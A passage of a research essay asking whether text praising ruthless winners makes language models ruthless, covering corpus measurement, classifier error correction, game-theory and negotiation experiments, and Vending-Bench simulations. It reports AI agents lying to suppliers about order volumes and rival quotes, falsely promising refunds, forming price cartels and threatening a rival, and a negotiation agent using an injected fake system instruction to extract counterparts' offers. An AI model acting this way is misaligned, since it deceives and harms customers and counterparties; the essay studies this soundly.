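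These categories can guide the sampling, but researchers still have to sample and label documents within each one. Johnson and colleagues found that storytelling features varied about 90% as much within a single topic or format as across their whole collection.

### Company disclosures and toxicity

Existing measures of harmful text would not capture how a corpus portrays ruthless success, so a new one is needed. The most common existing measure is toxicity, which automatic scorers estimate from rude, abusive or hateful language. A large collection of business text illustrates the problem.

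Wang and Levy (2024) built *BeanCounter*, a corpus of more than 159 billion tokens from EDGAR, the database where companies file the disclosures that US securities law requires. Less than 0.1% of it appears in C4, a widely used corpus of web text. They compared the toxicity of *BeanCounter* sentences that mention a nationality, religion, sex or other group identity with that of C4 sentences containing the same words. The average toxicity of the *BeanCounter* sentences was at least 59% lower for nearly all of the most common terms, and 77% lower for "Asian".

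They then continued pretraining two small models on 1 billion tokens of this text and gave them prompts that tend to draw out abusive language. The share of toxic replies fell from 5.8% to 3.9% for Pythia-1.4B and from 2.2% to 1.8% for Phi-1.5. Both models also improved slightly on two tests of financial language. Wang and Levy did not test whether the models' honesty changed or how the models negotiate.

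A lie to a supplier can be polite. The sentence "We have received a more competitive quotation and would welcome your best price" contains nothing abusive, but if the quotation doesn't exist, it is an example of the conduct in question. Wang and Levy's comparison would also have excluded it, because it mentions no group identity.

The sentences that scored highest show the opposite error. Those listed in an appendix to *BeanCounter* include an instruction to castrate the male offspring of breeding animals, and an anecdote in which a man named Emanuel recalls someone called Ovitz threatening to end his and his colleagues' careers. The anecdote is a real example of reported coercion, but it is listed under nationality because Emanuel mentions getting out of a "Chinese chair" and then swears. The method would have missed the same threat in a calm letter.

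The labelling scheme also tends to miss fraud in company filings. A fraudulent annual report usually describes a well-run company that is doing well, and nothing in the text shows that the figures are false, so a labeller would mark it as fair conduct, a win and approval. Wang and Levy used enforcement actions by the US securities regulator to move filings by known frauds into a separate set of about 0.3 billion tokens, but frauds that nobody caught remain in the main collection. They warn that training on business disclosures could produce models that "intentionally deceive the user in ways that are difficult to detect". The scheme measures how text portrays deceit, so researchers need outside evidence, such as enforcement records, to measure how much of the text is itself deceitful.

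### Who applies the labels

A keyword search would be easy to run, but it can't identify a writer's stance. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) used a dictionary of moral terms to find passages in which writers moralise, and found that the terms also occur in neutral reports. "Betrayed" and "cheated" appear in news stories, confessions and boasts.

People are better at this, although they disagree too. When two annotators labelled 200 documents for Ceron and colleagues, their average agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.89 on environmental protection to 0.48 on financial policy. Approval of ruthlessness could be at least as hard to judge. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that readers from different cultures may draw different lessons from the same story. Annotators from one country might therefore agree with each other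 and still miss how other readers would interpret a text. Publishing each annotator's labels would be better than publishing only the majority view.

Language models are the only affordable way to label hundreds of thousands of documents, but they may describe people's motives too charitably. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4 12B a story about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers. When asked to complete a sentence about the employee's motive, the model mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues at most 1% of the time, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people who read the same story. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model mentioned such a motive in 55% to 93% of completions.

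Wu and Shi also measured the model's internal activity while it rated motives in a similar story about a doctor, and found no sign that it detected more malice than its ratings showed. Telling a labelling model to be frank may therefore not help. But the employee and the doctor are potential whistleblowers, not ruthless competitors, and the human readers were guessing at the motives of fictional characters. The result is a reason to ask labelling models what a character did rather than why. It is also a reason to test these models, particularly since Johnson's and Ceron's teams both used a larger Gemma 4 model.

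### Correcting for classifier errors

Even an accurate classifier can badly misjudge how common something rare is. Its sensitivity is the share of ruthless-winner documents that it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other documents that it correctly leaves alone. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged share is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

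flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language models used as judges:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.8% flags 0.4% of documents. The true share is (0.004 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.002 / 0.798, or about 0.25%. In a million documents, about 2,500 are ruthless-winner text. The classifier finds about 2,000 of them and misses 500. It also wrongly flags 0.2% of the other 997,500, or about 2,000. About half of the 4,000 flagged documents are therefore false alarms, and a developer who removed every flagged document would lose about one harmless document for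 each ruthless-winner document removed.

Even a true share of 0.25% would come to about 15 billion tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's (5.9 trillion tokens), if the documents were of average length.

The estimate depends heavily on specificity. At 99.7% specificity the true share would be 0.13%, and at 99.6% it would be zero, because false alarms would account for every flag. Sensitivity matters less, since lowering it from 80% to 60% would raise the estimate only to 0.33%. Reaching 80% is still demanding, because the classifier has to label conduct, outcome and stance correctly. If errors on the three labels are independent, it needs to be correct about 93% of the time on each.

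Checking specificity by hand takes a lot of work because false positives are rare. Among 1,000 documents that aren't ruthless-winner text, this classifier should flag two, but by chance it could easily flag none or four. With none, the estimated true share would be 0.5%, and with four it would be zero. Checking 1,000 of the flagged documents is more efficient. If half are correct, the true share is 0.4% × 0.5 / 0.8, which is again 0.25%, and chance would shift the measured proportion by only about three percentage points. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because only about one in 2,000 unflagged documents is a missed one.

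Error rates also differ between kinds of text. The classifier that Ceron and colleagues used found 81% of the left-leaning documents in a sample from Dolma but only 59% of the left-leaning articles in a set of US news. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore recommends estimating error rates on documents drawn by the same random procedure as the main sample, with the same weights. A test set of famous tycoons' memoirs would overstate the classifier's accuracy on ordinary web pages. Researchers who want to compare sources should also correct the estimate for each source separately. Court reports describe many people who cheated but whom nobody praises, so they will probably produce more false positives than cookery pages, and a single correction for the whole corpus could overstate how often court reports praise fraud.

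## Testing for approval of ruthlessness in judgements, games and negotiations

Counting documents can show how often a corpus contains praise for people who cheat and win. To test whether a model has learned to approve of them too, a researcher can have it rate the people in vignettes that differ only in how someone behaved and how things turned out.

### Four versions of one purchase

One example is the café buyer who wants cheaper coffee beans. Her story has four versions. In two of them she invents a rival offer of $7 a kilo and tells the roaster about it, and in the other two the offer is real. Within each pair, the roaster matches the price in one version and sells his beans to someone else in the other. The model rates the buyer out of 10 for respect, competence and how far a new colleague should imitate her. The respect ratings in the table are invented.

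| Buyer's conduct | Wins | Loses | Gain from winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthless | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Fair | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Cost of ruthlessness | 2 | 3 | |

Lying lowers this model's respect for the buyer by three points if she loses (from 7 to 4) but by only two if she wins (from 8 to 6), so it judges her ruthlessness less harshly when she succeeds. The difference is (6 − 4) − (8 − 7) = 1 point. Comparing only the two liars would have given 2 points, because the model also rates honest winners 1 point above honest losers. It still prefers fair people strongly enough to rank the honest loser above the successful liar.

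Competence needs its own rating because a 9 for the successful liar may reflect only the model's knowledge that the lie worked. The imitation rating comes closest to measuring approval, but even it doesn't predict conduct, since some models label price-fixing wrong and then fix prices.

A one-point effect is easy to miss. If ratings within each cell have a standard deviation of 2 points, the effect has a standard error of 0.8 with 25 stories per cell and 0.4 with 100. The stories have to involve different trades and different lies, because rating one story a hundred times only shows how the model rates that story. The reason for losing also matters, because if the roaster sees through the lie, the model may rate the buyer lower for lying clumsily. It is better to have her lose by bad luck, for instance because the roaster sold his last sack an hour earlier.

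A story's mood may also affect the ratings. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models and found that positive emotion made them judge conduct more acceptable, while negative emotion made them judge it less so. The effect reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no moral judgements and was larger in less capable models. A model may therefore respect a buyer who gets her beans more than one who doesn't simply because her story ends happily. To check for this, the test can include a version in which the buyer loses the beans but hears the same evening that her sister has recovered from an operation. If that news raises respect as much as winning does, the ratings reflect mood rather than success.

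*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the point of view in everyday dilemmas systematically shifted whom models blamed, as did changing whether the verdict or the explanation came first. Small changes of wording had little effect. Verdicts were least stable in borderline cases, and reserve-price bluffs and silence about unbilled goods are both borderline. Researchers should therefore test all four versions from each point of view and in each question order.

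### Ratings from base models

An assistant's ratings don't show whether its standards came from pretraining or later training. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites earlier experiments in which training on human feedback made models' moral biases larger than those of base models. One was omission bias, the habit of judging harm more leniently when it comes from doing nothing. It reached 45 percentage points, compared with 5 in people. A model with this bias would probably excuse a buyer who keeps quiet about goods the supplier forgot to bill. A researcher who tested only the assistant could easily attribute that leniency to the pretraining corpus.

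A base model won't reliably give marks out of 10, but it can continue a story. A researcher could end all four versions with "Years later, people in the trade still spoke of her as a" and compare the probabilities the model gives to "legend" and "cheat". If success raises the probability of "legend" more for the liar than for the honest buyer, the model has learned to predict that people excuse lying when it succeeds. This measures the approval the model expects from other people, though a base model may have no approval of its own to measure. Running the same test on Olmo 3's base model and on the finished assistant would show whether post-training weakened, strengthened or created this tendency.

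### Business and friendship as frames for the same game

In a game, the model's own score is at stake, whereas ratings concern other people's conduct. The most popular game for such tests is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the usual version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

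A model that defects takes points at someone else's expense, but this doesn't meet the definition of ruthlessness, since the rules allow it and nobody has lied. These games therefore measure how a model acts, but only in mild cases.

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) tested whether the setting changes a model's choice to cooperate or defect. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 played single-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three related games, each set in five contexts. The players were two heads of state at a summit, two chief executives at a meeting, two industry leaders discussing a joint environmental commitment, two colleagues competing for a promotion, or two friends trying to reach a compromise. The points at stake were the same in every context. Each model played each of the 20 combinations of game and context 300 times.

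All three models cooperated most when the players were friends, and GPT-4 almost always cooperated with friends in every game. GPT-3.5 tended to defect more as a chief executive than as a friend or a head of state. In three of the four games, LLaMa-2 defected more as a chief executive than as a head of state or a colleague. Context influenced GPT-3.5 more than the points did, while the reverse was true of GPT-4.

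These results fit the persona mixture formula, with the friendship context giving more weight to loyal characters and the business context to self-interested ones. They also have a simpler explanation. When Lorè and Heydari had GPT-4 explain some of its choices, it wrote that the players' ultimate goal in the friendship version was to benefit the friendship, and that both firms in the business version aimed to maximise profit. The contexts apparently came with different goals, so the models may just have been following instructions. Because there was no version without a context, it is also unclear whether the business context made the models less cooperative or the friendship context made them more so.

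GPT-3.5 often defected even in the prisoner's delight, a game in which cooperating earns the most points whatever the other player does. It explained one such choice by claiming that 2 points are more than 3. Cooperation rates alone don't distinguish such arithmetic errors from malice.

A later design separates some of these influences. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with constant payoffs, in which the researchers vary how they describe the model's persona, the game and the record of past moves. They run each variant 30 times. If the program can't parse a model's reply after one retry, it records a defection, so in a comparison between models, one that formats its answers badly would look less cooperative.

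### Stories in the prompt

Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, came closer to the title question by giving models stories before a game. Four copies of Llama 3.1 70B each received 10 tokens a round for five rounds and decided how many to put into a shared pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally. A player who puts in t tokens therefore earns

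10 − t + 1.5 × (total contributions) / 4

If all four players contribute everything, each earns 15. If one of them contributes nothing, that player earns 21.25 and the others earn 11.25.

The researchers told each model in its prompt that its behaviour was influenced by a bedtime story its mother had read to it every night. Eight of the stories were about cooperation. For comparison, some models received a nonsensical story, an instruction to maximise their own reward, or nothing. When all four players had the same prompt, some of the cooperation stories led to much larger contributions than the nonsensical story or the instruction to maximise reward. When the researchers assigned the prompts at random, the players told to maximise their own reward earned the most, because they benefited from the contributions of players given cooperation stories.

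A story in the prompt can evidently change what a model does in a game, but this one came with a statement that it influenced the model. A model that is trained on the same story once, among billions of pages, gets no such hint. Großmann and colleagues also did not control how cheerful or complicated the stories were, and they point out that the cooperative ones are full of words about teamwork, which might have been enough to produce the effect. None of their stories celebrated a cheat. They list stories about deception as future work, which would test whether a ruthless winner in the prompt makes a model more selfish than an equally successful honest winner does.

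### Repeated games and "ruthless" model families

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a defector can expect retaliation. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas between language models and simple hand-written strategies, such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the prompt told the models that probability. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

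| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini "strategically ruthless", but the expected scores make its play look less sinister. With a 10% chance of ending after each round, a match lasts ten rounds on average, ignoring the tournaments' limit of 30. Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates can expect 10 × 3 = 30 points, and one who always defects can expect 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. With a 75% chance of ending, the average match lasts one and a third rounds, so cooperating earns 4 points and defecting about 5.3. The models' instructions were to maximise their total score, so Gemini's play in short matches was standard game theory. GPT-4o-mini's behaviour is harder to explain, because it became more trusting in short matches, where defecting scores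 higher.

How a model behaves after taking advantage of someone is more revealing. In a tournament that also included Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Claude went back to cooperating 65% of the time after it had defected against a cooperating opponent, compared with 32% for GPT-4o-mini and 16% for Gemini. When the model was the victim, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 47% and Gemini 9%. The models do differ in style, but they are small and now old, and each tournament ran only once.

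The styles did not last either. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in one-off experiments. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. This reversed the pattern in the earlier tournaments, where Google's models had looked more ruthless than OpenAI's.

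Such swings are hard to attribute to pretraining text about ruthless winners. Successive models from one company probably share a lot of web text, and the proportion about ruthless winners seems unlikely to have changed enough to cut cooperation by a factor of 33. Changes in post-training or model size are more plausible causes, and size clearly matters, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Affonso suggests that models play competitive games alike because they all absorbed the same formal and logical material in pretraining, and that larger models can represent more of the cooperative norms in the pretraining data. The games don't test either idea, because models from different developers differ in corpus, size and post-training.

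Gemini 3 Pro came nearer to deceit in the last round of Affonso's ten-round games. It cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Gemini's explanations mentioned trust and reputation until the ninth round, then strategy and defection. Gemini had made no promise, so this isn't lying, but a supplier who extended credit to such a partner before its final order would feel cheated.

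Results from other games are less consistent. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, GPT-4 defected for good in repeated games after a single defection by its opponent. *CoopEval* (2026) found that in two of its games GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o often defected in the first round, even though they would meet the same opponent again. In Affonso's bargaining games, models that often cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma demanded about as much as the others. If cooperation rates in one abstract game don't predict behavior in another, they are a poor guide to how a model will treat a supplier.

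Testing whether models know how to play ruthlessly requires a different method. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four recent models to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models then turned their strategies into programs, which played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. The aggressive strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote from a direct request earned only 45% as much as its cooperative ones. After Gemini 3.1 Pro had criticised and rewritten its aggressive strategies, they earned 92.5% as much as its cooperative ones.

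He then simulated evolution, with successful strategies spreading through a population of twelve. When the strategies started in equal numbers, cooperative ones won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt, which he describes as a cooperative bias. But he had assigned the attitudes, so the result is weak evidence of which one a model would choose. GPT-5.4 Mini had some of the most cooperative outcomes partly because it was bad at writing aggressive strategies. Aggressive strategies had their highest success rate in one set of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where they took over 77% of the time, but they had started with eight of the twelve places, which would have given them 67% by chance.

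### Warmth, dominance and deceit in negotiations

Unlike players in these games, negotiators can talk, so they can lie. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people from around the world to write prompts for negotiating agents and had the agents bargain with one another more than 180,000 times. The agents negotiated over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. They all ran on the same underlying model, so the differences between them came from the prompts.

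GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals, got better results overall and left their counterparts more satisfied. Dominant agents earned more points when they reached a deal, but the two sides created less value together. A prompt could be both warm and dominant, and there was no sign that the combination worked better or worse than expected from their separate effects.

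MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one entry, named "The Art of the Deal", whose agent was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, and it did poorly even at claiming value for itself. An agent named "Therapist 2.0" did much better. It was told to put building rapport above everything else, but also to use whatever it learned from listening "to get every drop of value you can out of this deal".

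The press release's title is too optimistic, though. The entry that was best at claiming value, "Inject+Voss", deceived its counterparts with a message disguised as a system instruction. The message asked for three offers, from opening to final, and promised that the sender would not see the answers. The agent then used the answers to bargain. Counterparts rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition, which lowered the agent's overall ranking because the organisers counted their satisfaction. A company that scored its agents only on price would have picked this one.

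Neither the warmth scale nor the dominance scale measures ruthlessness, because a warm agent can lie and a dominant one can be honest. Vaccaro and colleagues compare warmth with the "niceness" that won a series of prisoner's dilemma tournaments around 1980. But a nice strategy in those tournaments was one that never defected first, which describes conduct, while warmth mostly describes tone. To connect warmth with conduct, someone would have to count the false claims in the transcripts.

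The link between warmth and good results is also only a correlation. People who thought of asking for warmth may have written better prompts in other ways. Adding the same friendly sentence to a random half of the prompts would settle whether warmth itself helps. Curhan, one of the organisers, says in an interview with Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

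The competition mainly shows which instructions get good results. The counterparts' ratings come closer to measuring approval, and they show that the model gave low ratings to treatment it had itself used under another prompt. But the raters had lost to the trick, and an uninvolved rater might have rated the trick more favorably. Because the competition used only one model, it can't show whether pretraining had an effect.

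*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents made the most money with aggressive proposals that others frequently rejected, while the language models traded more cautiously. Aggression was profitable here, unlike in much of the MIT competition. Since the hardest bargainers were not language models, hard bargaining does not prove that an agent has learned from stories about hard bargainers.

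When agents bargain for people, a weak agent can do as much harm as a ruthless one. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* describes tests in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have in an even match. In one case, an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that the buyer had hoped to get for $500. Prices alone don't show whether such an agent was too honest to bluff or just bad at bargaining, so a test for ruthlessness also has to examine the messages.

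### Training GPT-4o to be selfish

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) changed the model itself in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, whereas the studies so far used existing models unaltered or changed the prompt. They first measured how GPT-4o plays a trust game, a game about splitting money, and a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. They also asked it what it expected the other player to do, so theirs is one of the few experiments to measure expectation and action together.

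GPT-4o predicted that 53% of first players would cooperate and 67% of second players would reciprocate. Among 112 people who had played the same games in an earlier laboratory experiment, the actual figures were 30% and 31%. GPT-4o therefore overestimated cooperation, the opposite of what one would expect from a model trained on stories of ruthless success. However, the prompt did not identify the other player, and a game about points may not trigger associations with business stories. GPT-4o had also been through post-training, so its base model may have made quite different predictions.

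Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma with step-by-step calculations of the best move. They derived the moves from a formula:

value = (1 − κ) × own payoff against the expected opponent + κ × own payoff against a copy of oneself

The second term represents the idea, associated with Kant, that people should act as they would want everyone to act. κ is 0 in the selfish version and 0.5 in the moral version.

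In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 34. The calculation assumes, in line with the laboratory results, that 28% of second players cooperate after the first player cooperates and 11% cooperate after the first player defects. A selfish first player should cooperate, because the expected score is 47.2 points (0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34), compared with 43.7 for defecting (0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38). A selfish second player should defect after the first player cooperates, because that earns 90 points instead of 81.

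The moral version judges that betrayal by how it does against both the expected opponent and a copy of the player. Against the expected opponent, betraying cooperators earns 51.2 and returning cooperation earns 49.7, averaged over both roles. Against a copy of itself, a player who betrays gets 90 in one role and 34 in the other, an average of 62, while one who returns cooperation gets 81 in both. If the two opponents are weighted equally, returning cooperation scores 65.3 and betrayal scores 56.6.

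The table shows average play before and after training.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Returns the other player's cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: shares the proceeds of the other's investment | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Splitting game: proposes equal shares | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

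GPT-4o almost always returned cooperation, but after training on 400 worked sums it never did. The original model still cooperated at high rates when the prompt told it to be purely self-interested.

The selfish version was not consistently selfish. It shared the proceeds in more than half of the trust games, which were not in its training data, although it would have earned more by keeping everything. It also cooperated as first player even when its own stated expectations favored defecting. In one game, those expectations implied 27.5 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training set contained too many cases in which cooperating first was correct. The model may have learned "cooperate first, then defect" as a habit without learning the aim behind it.

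Selfish play also did not obviously spread into general misconduct, whereas insecure code had done so in GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues report that fine-tuning made the model better at resisting jailbreaks and no worse at factual questions. Their benchmarks did not include open-ended questions like those that exposed the effects of insecure code, so they may have missed some spread. Still, worked calculations in a game with fixed rules give little evidence about whether their author is malicious, which should limit the damage if the persona account is right.

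Lu and colleagues also compared the models' moral judgements with the choices they said they would make. They described a self-driving car that must sacrifice either its passengers or 20 pedestrians. The selfish version rated saving more lives as entirely appropriate, 100 out of 100, whether its fellow passenger was a relative or a coworker. But its willingness to buy a car programmed that way was 87.5 out of 100 with a coworker on board and only 20 with a relative. The moral version's willingness was 67 with a coworker and 66 with a relative. If the researchers had asked only for judgements, the two versions would have looked almost identical. Asking models only to judge vignettes about a lying buyer could hide a similar difference.

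All of this happened without any change to the pretraining corpus. GPT-4o could already defect, and the fine-tuning examples made it do so without praising people who get rich by defecting. The experiment shows that selfish conduct doesn't require admiring text, and that a finished model's play can obscure what it learned in pretraining. It leaves open whether admiring text would produce the same conduct. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini behaved much like ideal selfish players without this fine-tuning. This again suggests that the cause is a difference in training other than stories, though Lu and colleagues did not isolate it.

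The last experiment put pairs of identical models in charge of two competing firms for 300 rounds. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, all the models charged more than the competitive price. Ordinary GPT-4o charged the most, close to the monopoly price, followed by the selfish version and then the moral one. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, the selfish pair's prices scattered around $1.47 and the moral pair often went below it, while GPT-4o stayed somewhat above. There were only three runs for each pairing and prompt, so the exact ranking may not hold up. But GPT-4o, which had looked kindest in the laboratory games, overcharged customers most, because cooperation between rival firms benefits the firms and raises prices for their customers.

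## What models do when they run simulated businesses

A model running a simulated shop has more ways to cheat than a model in a pricing game, which can do little except set a price. The shopkeeper also bargains with suppliers, answers complaints and writes to competitors, and it can cheat in any of these dealings. Andon Labs built its vending simulations mainly to test whether models can manage a business for a year without losing track of what they are doing. The evidence about honesty comes from the emails, notes and reasoning the models wrote during the simulations.

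### How Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena work

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the model plays Charles Paxton, an AI agent with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine and collects the cash. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the model goes more than ten days in a row without being able to pay. A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

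Some suppliers try to exploit the model by quoting unreasonable prices, or by offering one deal and delivering a worse one. Even honest suppliers try to get as much as they can. This gives the model good reason to distrust a supplier's prices, but it doesn't justify inventing prices of its own. Deliveries also arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers write in to demand refunds.

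The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. The system prompt, the model's standing instructions, says the model will be "judged solely" on that balance and should do whatever it takes to maximise it. A refund lowers the score, and a lie that gets the model cheaper soda raises it.

Vending-Bench Arena puts several models at the same location, each with its own vending machine. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. Customers almost always choose the cheapest drink, so price wars are common. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that in a July 2026 round the models knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were, because they all had human pseudonyms. They could also report one another to management. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every report got the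 same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing further happened.

Balances from the two versions are not comparable, because a model on its own has no competitors. The press sometimes mixes them up. Claude Opus 5 earned its record average of $11,182 alone, but TechRepublic presents it as the result of a competition and says the model reached it partly by breaking agreements with rivals. In the Arena, Opus 5 averaged about $7,000 and came second.

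### Claude models before May 2026

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the earlier models, turned down collusion on principle. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares it with later models and quotes its reasoning that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion".

Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. The claim got it a 40% discount, but the website Claude World reports that the model had also been buying from others and ordered from this supplier only once more. According to the business magazine Inc., Opus 4.6 then thanked the supplier and said that other distributors were still quoting much less, around $0.50 to $0.80 for chips. Andon Labs says the model had made these quotes up. Both statements go well beyond a bluff about a reserve price, because the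 supplier was basing its discount on what the model said about its orders and the market.

Opus 4.6 also avoided paying refunds. Its review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies, with savings of hundreds of dollars. Refusing a claim that may be exaggerated is ordinary business, but telling a customer that a refund is on its way and then keeping the money is deceit. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, lied about paying refunds, created price cartels and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

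In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel, an agreement between competitors to keep prices up. The rivals ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Their willingness to join matters for the title question because, if models from three developers accept a cartel as soon as someone proposes it, the proposer's character explains only part of what happened.

Opus 4.7 behaved the same way as Opus 4.6 and made more money, averaging $10,937 alone compared with $8,018. It then lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5.5 had used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an obvious interest in the comparison, but Andon Labs later agreed, giving GPT-5.5 as an example of a model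 that scored well without misconduct. GPT-5.5 cited real prices to suppliers and refunded customers.

GPT-5.5's win doesn't show that honesty is the better strategy everywhere. On its own, GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524, about $3,400 less than Opus 4.7. It may have won because it was better at competing on price, which matters more when customers have several machines to choose from.

### Opus 4.8, more honest and easier to cheat

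Andon Labs found no sign in Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, of its predecessors' deceptive or power-seeking conduct, apart from some price-fixing. The model also earned much less than they had. Anthropic had removed business training from it, which could account for both changes, so the result may not show that honest models lose.

But Opus 4.8's losses had little to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors' prices, refused to lower the price when sales stopped, and wrote about "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

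Negotiation is the only one of Opus 4.8's weaknesses that its honesty might explain. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and both its lies and its persistence may have contributed. A researcher could estimate how much the lies mattered by replacing each invented quote in Opus 4.7's emails with a plain request for the same price, then sending both versions to the same simulated suppliers.

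The improvement in conduct was also smaller than it sounds. In one Arena game, Opus 4.8 agreed to a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When a rival, Eastport, broke the agreement, Opus 4.8 wrote that it and a third seller had "far deeper reserves" and that Eastport "would bleed out first" in a price war. It then asked Eastport to restore its prices. Andon Labs treats this as part of the price-fixing. It is also coercion under the first section's definition of ruthlessness, because Opus 4.8 threatened a smaller competitor with ruin unless it charged customers more.

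### Fable 5 and a test of the cartel counts

Andon Labs considers Claude Fable 5, which it tested in June 2026, a partial return to the earlier habits. Fable 5 lied to a supplier, saying that a competing distributor was quoting lower prices. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished last of the three.

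Five games are too few for firm conclusions, so Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in business simulations of its own besides Vending-Bench. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did in 4 of 12.

| Model | Runs with a cartel | Runs without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Opus 4.8 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 24 |

The cartel rates are 75% and 33%. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. It keeps the totals fixed, with cartels in 13 of the 24 runs, and assumes chance determines which 12 runs belong to Fable 5.

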